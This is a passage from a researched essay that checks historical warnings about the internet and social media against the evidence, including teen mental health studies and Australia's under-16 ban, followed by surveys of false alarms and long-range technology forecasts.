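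The council blamed rumour on journalists who competed around the clock. In 2018 Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues traced about 126,000 stories that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, mainly because of ordinary users rather than automated accounts.

The council also noticed "an apparent decline in serious reporting", and the decline went much further than it expected. American newspapers had about 71,000 newsroom employees in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center. The main reason was that advertisers moved to Google, Facebook and free listing sites. Newspapers' advertising income fell from $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2022.

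The causal evidence is clearest for the concern about hatred. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. When anti-refugee posts were common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the site. The difference disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages, which is hard to explain unless the posts contributed to the attacks.

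The council also feared that Western secular culture would overwhelm traditional societies, especially in marriage and family life. Nobody has separated the internet's effect on families from those of television, migration and city life, so that claim remains unresolved. The council also worried that people would use personalised news to raise "electronic barriers against unfamiliar ideas". This was the first step in Sunstein's argument, and the same evidence applies.

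### Doubts that the network would be useful

Clifford Stoll was an astronomer who had spent two decades online and had once caught a hacker. In a Newsweek essay of 27 February 1995, headlined "The Internet? Bah!", he mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers online, writing "Uh, sure" (The 1995 Blog, *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago*, 2015). He also wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper, no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher and no computer network would change how government works.

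Amazon sold its first book to the public less than five months later. Online sales now make up about 16% of American retail trade. Weekday newspaper circulation in the United States fell from about 58 million in 1995 to 21 million in 2022, even counting digital subscriptions. Stoll's doubts about government now look mistaken in some places, such as Estonia, where just over half of voters cast their ballots online in 2023. He was right about teachers. When schools moved online during the Covid-19 pandemic, pupils lost roughly a third of a year's learning.

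Stoll's reasoning was better than his conclusions. He wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet (the passage is in Elon University's archive of predictions), and he was nearly right at the time. He also complained that it took him 15 minutes to find the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. But companies could make money by fixing these problems. Netscape introduced encryption for payments in 1995, and Google was founded in 1998. Stoll judged the internet by the network he had known for twenty years. W. Joseph Campbell (2018) notes in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that Stoll's 1995 book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, had little to say about the World Wide Web.

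Stoll was more accurate about how people behave. He wrote that an open network resembled citizens band radio, with its "harrasment [sic], and anonymous threats", as reproduced in Gizmodo's *The Internet?* In a 2020 Pew survey, 41% of Americans said they had experienced online harassment. Stoll later called his article a "howler", according to the Houston Press, but its warning about harassment was accurate.

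In a 1990 talk to German computer scientists, "Informing Ourselves to Death", the New York University media critic Neil Postman argued that a lack of information does not cause hunger, crime or broken families, so more of it will not cure them. He granted that computers served large organisations such as armies, airlines and tax offices, but he thought they would mostly make ordinary people easier to track and easier targets for advertisers.

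Postman was right about tracking. Companies now sell advertisements using detailed records of what people read and buy, and in 2018 Facebook admitted that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica may have obtained the data of up to 87 million users. His claim about information was too sweeping. When an Indian company put internet kiosks in villages in Madhya Pradesh, soybean farmers could see market prices before they sold. Aparajita Goyal estimated in 2010 that the kiosks raised their profits by about a third. But hunger has persisted despite search engines, mostly because of war and poverty, much as he said.

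Most forecasts that the network would fail proved wrong within a decade, while many forecasts of harm came true at least in part. Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Companies profited from making the internet easier to use but often had less to gain from removing rumours and abuse, which also held people's attention. The harms also depended on the network's success, because online rumours and theft can reach only people who use the internet. The contrast may be exaggerated, though, because people still share Stoll's article because they enjoy seeing how wrong it was.

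### Harms that the warnings missed

The pornography warnings concerned people who would look at sexual images and did not mention people who would appear in them against their will. In a 2016 survey by the research institute Data & Society, 4% of American internet users said that someone had posted intimate pictures of them without consent or threatened to. Posting such pictures became easy only when phones had cameras and websites let anyone publish, neither of which was common in 1995.

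Critics foresaw online fraud but not that people would be forced to commit it. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia lure people with false job offers, lock them in compounds and force them to defraud strangers online, often through fake romances. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held this way.

| Claim | Verdict |
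|---|---|
| **Postman, 1990** | |
| Institutions will find ordinary people easier to track | Borne out |
| More information will not cure hunger or social ills | Open: it has helped in some cases |
| **Stoll, 1995** | |
| People will not buy books and newspapers online | Failed |
| No online database will replace the daily newspaper | Failed for most readers |
| No network will change how government works | Failed in some countries |
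| No CD-ROM can replace a competent teacher | Held |
| An open network will be full of harassment and threats | Borne out |
| **Time and Grassley, 1995** | |
| Most pictures on the internet are pornographic | False when made |
| Children will easily find pornography online | Borne out; the harm it does is open |
| Sexual predators will use the network to exploit children | Borne out |
| **Kraut and colleagues, 1998** | |
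| Internet use makes people lonelier and more depressed | False alarm for most early users; open for introverts |
| Internet use increases stress | Borne out, but the effect was small |
| **Sunstein, 2001** | |
| People will filter out opposing views | False alarm for most news readers; partly borne out on Facebook |
| Like-minded groups will become more extreme | Borne out in experiments |
| The internet will polarise democracies | Open: measured effects are small, and some come from feeds that companies design |
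| **Pontifical Council, 2002** | |
| Access will divide rich from poor and men from women | Borne out, though the gaps have narrowed |
| Corporations will gain power at the expense of states | Right for the wrong reasons: the size of the services mattered more than deregulation |
| Rumour will spread and serious reporting will decline | Right for the wrong reasons: users spread the rumours, and newspapers lost their advertising |
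| Hate sites will divide people | Borne out |
| Governments will censor the network and use it in conflicts | Borne out |
| Western secular culture will overwhelm traditional cultures | Open |
| **Named in no prominent warning** | |
| People will post others' intimate pictures without consent | Missed harm |
| Gangs will force captives to commit online fraud | Missed harm |

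## Social media and the mental health of the young

Robert Kraut found that the internet made people lonelier. The effect faded within three years, but the same fear returned when teenagers got smartphones. About a quarter of Americans aged 12 to 17 had one in 2011, and nearly all did by 2018. They used them largely for social media such as Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, where people post pictures and messages and react to other people's.

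Over the same years young Americans reported much more depression. In the US government's yearly survey of drug use and health, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Researchers still disagree about how much of that rise social media caused.

### The warnings

Three institutions published warnings in May 2023. The mildest was the American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on Social Media Use in Adolescence* (2023), which said that using social media "is not inherently beneficial or harmful to young people". It said most effects depended on the teenager and on what they saw and did online. It advised parents to protect sleep and to supervise children aged 10 to 14 closely, and acknowledged that findings about cause were "rare".

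Vivek Murthy, the US Surgeon General, who speaks for the government on public health, went further in *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* (2023). He granted that social media gives some teenagers friends and support, but saw "ample indicators" of "a profound risk of harm". He wrote that nobody had enough evidence to tell whether social media was "sufficiently safe" for children, and called them "unknowing participants in a decades-long experiment".

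The third came from the Vatican's media office, the Dicastery for Communication, which succeeded the council that wrote *Ethics in Internet*. The dicastery's *Towards Full Presence* (2023) warned Christians of all ages that websites and apps "are programmed to prey on our human desire for acknowledgment", and that people were losing the ability to think deeply. Pope Leo XIV turned to children in an encyclical, mainly about artificial intelligence, that he signed in May 2026. *Pope Leo and the Digital Missionaries* (Izquierdo Hübner, 2026) quotes his view that early and unsupervised use can harm sleep, attention and emotional regulation, and his call for legal age limits.

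The best-known warning is a book, *The Anxious Generation* (March 2024), by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University. Haidt argued that between 2010 and 2015 a childhood spent on phones replaced one spent playing with other children, and that this was the main cause of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression. He said it left teenagers with less sleep and less time with friends, broke up their attention and made some of them addicted. He wanted no smartphones before high school and no social media before 16.

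Three months later, in *Why I'm calling for a Warning Label on Social Media Platforms*, Murthy (2024) asked Congress to require warning labels. He called young people's mental health an emergency and social media "an important contributor" to it. He wrote that in an emergency "you don't have the luxury to wait for perfect information".

### The academies' answer

A committee of American scientists had reached a less alarming conclusion in December 2023. Its review, published as the National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes teenagers' health "at the population level". The committee listed dangers, including lost sleep and unhealthy comparison with others, but considered broad restrictions on access "neither practical nor desirable". Linda Charmaraman, who had sat on the psychologists' panel, told the Los Angeles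 Times in *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023) that she too wanted more conclusive evidence before any sweeping limits.

In 2023 Murthy and the committee disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Murthy said that social media had not been shown to be safe, and the committee said that it had not been shown to harm teenagers in general. They differed over who should bear the burden of proof, as Kass and Edwards had over IVF. In 2024, however, Murthy called social media an important contributor to the mental health crisis among young people, a causal claim that the committee had declined to make.

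The label is easier to defend. Murthy wanted it to state that social media "is associated with significant mental health harms for adolescents", according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Surgeon general calls for mental health warnings on social media*. "Associated with" is accurate even if depressed teenagers merely use social media more, though most readers would take it to mean "causes". *The Surgeon General's Misleading Claims About Social Media's Risk To Children* (2024), from the ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that the risk is nothing like that of tobacco. The objection is fair as to the size of the risk. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, while Murthy cited a doubling of the risk of poor mental health.

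### What surveys show

That doubling comes from a 2019 study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 by Kira Riehm and colleagues. After allowing for earlier mental health, they found that teenagers who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about twice the risk of having both emotional and behavioural problems as those who spent none. Their risk of emotional problems alone, such as anxiety and depression, was 60% to 78% higher.

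Also in 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford University examined three large surveys covering about 355,000 British and American teenagers. Researchers can get almost any answer from such data by choosing the questions and statistical adjustments, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. At that correlation, a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average (heavier than about 84% of others) would typically be at the 47th or 48th percentile of well-being instead of the 50th. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as strong a link with low well-being.

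Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge replied that this average combined social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they estimated a correlation of 0.15 to 0.20. At 0.20, a girl with the same heavy use would typically be at about the 58th percentile for symptoms of depression, which is worth worrying about if social media is the cause.

Surveys can rarely show whether social media causes depression. The National Academies committee gave the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and turns to social media for comfort. Depression may appear months later, so the social media use comes first without being the cause. The committee also cited a review of more than 200 papers that found that social media use had small links to depression, but also to feeling connected to others.

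The age at which children use social media may matter more than how many hours they spend on it. In 2022 Orben and colleagues found that heavier use predicted a later fall in life satisfaction among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 Australians aged 10 to 15 and found more symptoms of anxiety and depression among those who had started younger. Age at first use explained about 5% of the variation in anxiety and 3% in depression. These shares are larger than those Orben and Przybylski found, but parents who let an eight-year-old use Instagram may differ from other parents in other ways.

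### When Facebook came to the colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. In a 2022 paper, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared how students' answers to a national health survey changed at colleges that had just got Facebook and at colleges that did not have it yet. This comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all students alike, such as the economy.

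Students' mental health got worse at colleges where Facebook arrived. Depression rose by 9% and anxiety by 12% from their earlier levels, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's advisory. One of the researchers estimated that this could mean more than 300,000 new cases of depression nationwide, or roughly two in every hundred of the country's about 17 million undergraduates. The effect was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those who lived off campus.

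This is the best evidence that social media can harm a whole population, but it comes from students who were mostly 18 to 22 and used an early version of Facebook. They opened it on a computer, and it had no news feed until September 2006. Murthy reasoned that younger teenagers would be more vulnerable, which is plausible. Newer social media might also do more harm than early Facebook, or less.

### Paying people to leave

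Experiments can separate cause from correlation by choosing at random who stops using social media. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues published the first large one in 2020. They recruited Americans who were willing to close their Facebook accounts for four weeks for $102, and paid a random group of them to do it before the 2018 elections. The people who closed their accounts gained about an hour of free time a day, felt slightly better, saw more of their family and friends, and knew less about the news.

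In 2025 Allcott and a larger team reported on more than 35,000 people who had agreed to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election. Some stayed off for six weeks, and the comparison group for one week. The table lists these results beside those of the college study. The last column shows where a person who would otherwise have been exactly average ends up.

| Study | Change in mental health or well-being, in standard deviations | Percentile of an average person afterwards |
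|---|---|---|
| Facebook arrives at a college | 0.085 worse | 47th |
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 better | 54th |
| Leaving Facebook for six weeks, 2020 | 0.06 better | 52nd |
| Leaving Instagram for six weeks, 2020 | 0.04 better | 52nd |
| Leaving Instagram, women under 25 only | About 0.11 better | 54th |

The results agree surprisingly well, and all the effects are small. Even these may be overestimates, because people who have given up Facebook know it and may expect to feel better. The result in the last row comes from one of many subgroups, so it needs to be replicated. The more serious limitation is that the participants were adults, while the warnings concern children. Trials that assign teenagers to more or less social media are extremely rare.

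Results from smaller trials vary more. When the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024, he could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had mixed day-long trials with ones lasting weeks, and that people who stop a habit often feel worse at first. When they grouped the trials by length, they found gains of about 0.2 standard deviations in the longer ones, though most of those trials were small.

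### Haidt's argument about groups

Haidt's larger objection is that such trials test the effect of individuals leaving social media, rather than whole groups. A girl who leaves Instagram by herself may sleep better, but she no longer knows what her friends there are talking about. If they all left, they would have to meet in person. An experiment on individuals therefore measures the benefit of leaving minus the harm of being left out, and could show almost no effect even if social media had made the whole class miserable.

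Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for this in 2023. American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while everyone else kept it. But they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Many were evidently using something they wished did not exist. The study measured their preferences, though, and not whether TikTok made them depressed.

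Surveys have a related problem. The National Academies committee pointed out that in a population made up entirely of smokers, smoking could explain hardly any of the differences in who gets lung cancer. Because nearly every teenager is online, comparing heavy users with lighter ones may likewise miss most of the harm.

Haidt's critics accept that group effects are possible and ask for evidence of their size. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that the science did not support his claim that technology was rewiring children's brains and causing an epidemic of mental illness. Evidence on whole groups is also mixed. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared Facebook's spread in 72 countries with well-being between 2008 and 2019 and found no sign of widespread harm, but their survey covered only people aged 15 and over, leaving out the ages at which Haidt expects the most damage.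 In 2025 Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared pupils at 30 English schools, some with strict phone rules and others with relaxed ones, and found no difference in well-being. However, pupils at the strict schools did not spend less time on their phones over the whole day.

A rough calculation shows how large group effects would have to be. Suppose symptoms of depression follow a bell curve, and the 12% of girls with the most symptoms in 2010 counted as depressed. Worsening everyone's symptoms by 0.09 standard deviations, about what the better studies suggest, would raise the share to 14%. Raising it to 29% would take a shift of about 0.62, nearly seven times as large. The college study includes group effects, since whole colleges got Facebook at once, and it found a shift of only 0.085 standard deviations. Haidt can answer that a website on a desktop computer did not displace sleep and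 friendship as a phone does, which may be true, though nobody has measured it.

Other causes may have contributed. Janet Currie and Adriana Corredor-Waldron found that much of the rise in young people's suicide-related hospital visits in New Jersey followed changes in screening and record-keeping. Such changes explain less of the rise in the national survey, which asks teenagers directly. Depression among American teenagers of both sexes then fell from about 21% in 2021 to 15% in 2024, although nearly all still used social media. The end of the pandemic probably explains some of the fall.

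### Australia's ban

On 10 December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts. The ban covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, and companies that do not take reasonable steps to enforce it face fines of up to A$50 million, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). The ban could in principle test Haidt's idea, because it applies to every child at once.

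Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had little effect so far, because most children stayed on the platforms. University of Newcastle researchers followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Three months into the ban, more than 85% of the under-16s in the study were still using the restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Many met age checks that asked only for a self-declared age or a photograph, and 15–19% of the adolescents used a fake account. Daily use held steady at ages 12 and 13 and fell slightly at 14 and 15. In the internet regulator's own study, the share of children with accounts fell only from 52% to 42%, according to Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), and parents knew less than before about what their children were doing online, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's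 *Study* (2026).

This was predictable, since three-quarters of the social media users Bilston and colleagues surveyed in the weeks before the ban said they planned to keep using the platforms, though a few of these were about to turn 16.

The government defended the law by comparing it with minimum drinking ages (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026)). The comparison is partly fair. American states that raised the drinking age to 21 had roughly 16% fewer crashes among the drivers affected, although many teenagers kept drinking. But shops and bars enforced the drinking age, while the platforms' age checks are still weak.

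No results on mental health have appeared yet, and the first ones may not be very informative. Suppose the ten in every hundred children who lost their accounts each gained 0.09 standard deviations. The average over all children would then rise by 0.009. Detecting that by comparing two separate groups would take 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / 0.009², or about 260,000 children in each. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*, plan to survey the same children four times, which is more efficient, but they will still be able to detect only large effects. If they find nothing, that will be very weak evidence about social media, because the ban removed so few children's accounts. Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey are preparing similar laws, and the country that enforces its law best will provide a better test.

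### Harms that an average hides

The average effect can be small even when a few people are severely harmed. If social media worsened the mental health of 2% of teenagers by 1.5 standard deviations and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.03 standard deviations, smaller than any effect in the table above, but 2% of Americans aged 12 to 17 is about half a million people. The average would be the same if every teenager's mental health worsened by 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers have to study particular harms to tell these cases apart.

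Sexual extortion is the clearest harm, and nobody disputes its cause. Criminals pose as girls online, persuade teenage boys to send intimate pictures, then demand money to keep the pictures private. Between October 2021 and March 2023 American investigators received more than 13,000 reports of this crime against minors, involving at least 12,600 victims and at least 20 suicides. Victims were about one in 2,000 American teenagers, too few to show up in a survey of average well-being. Murthy mentioned such extortion in 2023, when it was already widespread. Earlier warnings about online predators concerned adults seeking sex, and seem not to have covered gangs seeking money.

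Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is more common. About 14% of the Australians aged 10 to 15 in the government's survey had experienced such behaviour. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, told the US Senate in 2023 about an internal survey by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In it, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances within the past week.

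A ban might not reduce these crimes. The 2025 review *Technology‐Facilitated Sexual Abuse and Exploitation of Children Is Everyone's Problem* raises the possibility that children who break the ban will be more afraid to tell an adult about abuse, and that abusers will exploit this fear.

Compulsive use is harder to judge, because people disagree about where enjoyment ends and compulsion begins. Platforms keep people looking at advertisements by sending notifications, starting the next video automatically and letting users scroll without end. In a 2022 experiment with adults, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 31% of social media use came from failures of self-control. If the same share held for teenagers, who average about 3.5 hours a day by Murthy's figures, such failures would account for about 65 minutes of their daily use. A third or more of American girls aged 11 to 15 say they feel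 "addicted" to a platform.

Internal documents show that Meta knew of some of these problems, though the most quoted one is weaker evidence than it seems. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked a slide in 2021 that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta correctly replied that the figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. Court papers unsealed in November 2025 describe a more telling study from 2020, in which Meta's researchers found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and said that its method was flawed. The company did not share this evidence of harm, but the result agrees with what Allcott's team had published, so Meta was not hiding a catastrophe.

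Juries considered these questions in 2026. On 24 March a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case about children's safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube responsible for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)), and awarded her $6 million (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Her case concerned the design of the services. Section 230 would have blocked many claims about other users' posts. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)).

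The Los Angeles jurors had to decide only whether the design more likely than not played a substantial part in one person's harm. Their decision is consistent with the committee's finding about the whole population, and with the advice in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, a 2026 review of the clinical evidence, that doctors who find threats, self-harm content or severe sleep loss should do more than recommend less screen time.

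### Did the institutions warn in time?

When Murthy published his advisory in 2023, up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 and nearly 40% of those aged 8 to 12 used social media. Facebook had been open to anyone over 13 since 2006. The warnings that year were therefore more claims about current harm than predictions of future harm.

Some people had warned about social media earlier. In his 2009 message for the Church's World Communications Day, Pope Benedict XVI cautioned that an obsessive desire for online contact could isolate people from those around them and disturb their rest. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics warned of "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media. By then, about three-quarters of American teenagers who went online used social networks. The evidence for the pediatricians' claim was thin, and in 2013 Lauren Jelenchick and colleagues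 found no link between Facebook use and depression among 190 university students. A study that small would easily have missed an effect as large as the one Braghieri's team later found.

So an earlier and louder warning would have rested on weak evidence, but the delay made better evidence harder to get. Braghieri's team could measure Facebook's effect because it reached some colleges before others. Instagram and TikTok spread to teenagers everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. Around 2010, health officials could have asked for a staged release to under-16s, or for access to the companies' data, without proof of harm. If they had, the argument over Haidt's book might now be largely settled.

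| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| **Benedict XVI, 2009** | |
| Obsessive online contact may isolate people and disturb their rest | Open, leaning toward borne out for sleep: heavy users sleep worse, but the cause is uncertain |
| **American Academy of Pediatrics, 2011** | |
| Heavy use may make teenagers depressed | Open: trials with adults find small effects, and there are few with teenagers |
| **American Psychological Association, 2023** | |
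| Social media is not harmful or beneficial in itself | Held so far |
| **Surgeon General, 2023 and 2024** | |
| Nobody has shown that social media is safe enough for children | Borne out |
| Criminals use the platforms to exploit and extort children | Borne out, though the harm was already widespread |
| Social media is an important cause of the mental health crisis | Open: the measured effects are real but small |
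| **Vatican, 2023, and Leo XIV, 2026** | |
| Platforms exploit the desire for acknowledgment | Borne out for features such as public counts of likes; how much harm they do is open |
| People are losing the ability to think deeply | Open |
| Early use can harm children's sleep and emotions | Open, leaning toward borne out for some children |
| **National Academies, 2023** | |
| The evidence does not show harm across the whole population of teenagers | Held so far, though the college study points the other way for young adults |
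| **Haidt, 2024** | |
| Phones and social media are the main cause of the rise in teenage depression | Open: measured effects are about a seventh of what the rise would require |
| Trials on individuals miss most of the harm | Open: no country has yet enforced a ban well enough to tell |
| **Named in no prominent early warning** | |
| Gangs will extort money from teenage boys over intimate pictures | Missed harm |

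## Earlier attempts to count warnings and false alarms

Nobody seems to have counted how often moral warnings about technology come true. Researchers have counted related things, such as needless regulations and the predictions of famous futurists. Their results range from fewer than one false alarm in 20 to more than nine failed predictions in ten, mostly because they chose and scored their cases differently.

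### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a set of case studies published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. In these cases, people had warned of a danger and governments had failed to act. The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a serious suspected danger before the proof is complete. Critics say that governments following it often take needless precautions. The report's editors asked industry for examples, but no suitable ones emerged.

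The second volume, in 2013, dealt with that gap. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched books, articles and websites and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, then compared each with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization or, where none existed, with national reviews or journal articles.

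A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had suspected a risk and taken regulatory action against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. High confidence started at 67% on the scale used.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
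| No government regulated it | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. By then they had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and six of those patients had died.

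The other three cases did less damage. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for about 20 years, although it is safe for consumers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to return. The fungus returned but did much less harm than the year before.

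Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already reported the same count in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They concluded that worry about false alarms was not a good argument against precaution.

### Why four in 88 is not the false alarm rate

The 88 cases are warnings that critics had called false alarms, and 28 of them appear in a single publication by Lieberman and Kwon for the American Council on Science and Health, a group partly funded by industry. Four of the 88 met a strict definition of a false alarm. Critics pick out the warnings that look worst, so their list should contain more false alarms than a fair sample of warnings would. But the strict definition lowers the count, probably by more than the critics' selection raises it.

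One reason is that it leaves out alarms that led to no regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm, and it did harm because British parents stopped vaccinating their children. An epidemic around Swansea in 2012 and 2013 produced more than 1,200 reported cases of measles. The alarm over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is also left out. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits over birth defects, and US regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again thirty years later. Some of the omitted alarms were justified, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

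The burden of proof has a larger effect. Showing that a substance harms somebody is much easier than showing that it harms nobody, so many harmless things are classed as undecided. Hansen and Tickner classed genetically modified organisms and the effect of Bt maize on monarch butterflies this way. The evidence is now good enough to call the alarms about Bt pollen and about GM foods on sale false.

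However, it is sometimes right to wait before scoring a warning. Silicone breast implants are also on the undecided list. US regulators restricted them in 1992, partly over fears of autoimmune disease, and in 1999 an Institute of Medicine panel found no good evidence for that link. Someone scoring the warning in 2000 would have called it a false alarm. Regulators later connected textured implants to a rare lymphoma, so the warning was right that implants could be harmful but wrong about the disease.

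The rate depends heavily on what one does with these two categories:

| Treatment of the 88 cases | False alarms | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Also count every unregulated alarm as false | 15 of 56 | 27% |
| Count the undecided cases as false too | 47 of 88 | 53% |

The last two rows are upper limits. Careful researchers also disagree about individual cases. In 2004 the sociologist Allan Mazur classed the fear of the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner called the flavouring a real risk.

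Their best-supported finding is that nearly a third of the warnings critics called false alarms were about real dangers, including the thinning of the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

### Precautions taken decades early

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for people who had prepared for a severe danger long before it arrived, as precedents for preparing for risks from advanced AI. The research group found 20 cases by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a reward for good leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case and scored it out of ten on seven criteria. Two of these made up about two-thirds of the total: how many years ahead people acted, and how little chance they had to learn from mistakes along the way.

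The group's benchmark was the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret, and no case scored higher. The average score was 5.6. The group found no clear example of what it was looking for, but thought six cases deserved more study.

These scores measure foresight, not accuracy. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99, slightly above the Asilomar conference, which AI Impacts included for comparison because Grace had already studied it. Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed a few million.

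The best score among the 20 was 7.11, for Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little penicillin would breed resistant microbes. According to the survey, the warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented resistant bacteria. That is roughly true of the bacteria that cause pneumonia, but doctors had found resistant staphylococci by 1942, so the danger Fleming correctly described had already begun.

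### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

The American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. It looked for studies that had checked large collections of old forecasts, gathered more forecasts itself, and paid the researchers who had done the most transparent study to do another. It concluded that almost nothing useful could be learned from this work.

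The most common problem was vague wording. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be judged right or wrong without knowing what "reliable" means. Precise forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, but it overestimated the rise by only about a quarter.

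Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is excellent for someone who claimed 50% confidence and poor for someone who claimed 90%. Hardly anyone recorded what an ordinary educated person would have guessed at the time, so nobody can tell hard predictions from easy ones. Most forecasters had little reason to be careful, because nobody planned to check their work.

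The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions and recording the probabilities they gave. People often cite him as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Open Philanthropy found that the decline in his data was smaller than that claim suggests, and that few of his ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported that, in forecasts of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders.

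The best-known forecasts of this kind are in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that about 45% counted as accurate when a panel of eight experts later rated them. The panel rated the pervasive use of computers in business among the most accurate forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining among the least accurate.

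Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list, which might mean only that they thought most items had a good chance. Muehlhauser rejects that reading because the book also lists "less likely" innovations, with odds that imply chances of up to 83%. Kahn and Wiener must therefore have thought the items on the first list were more likely than that, so they were badly overconfident.

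### Are futurists any good?

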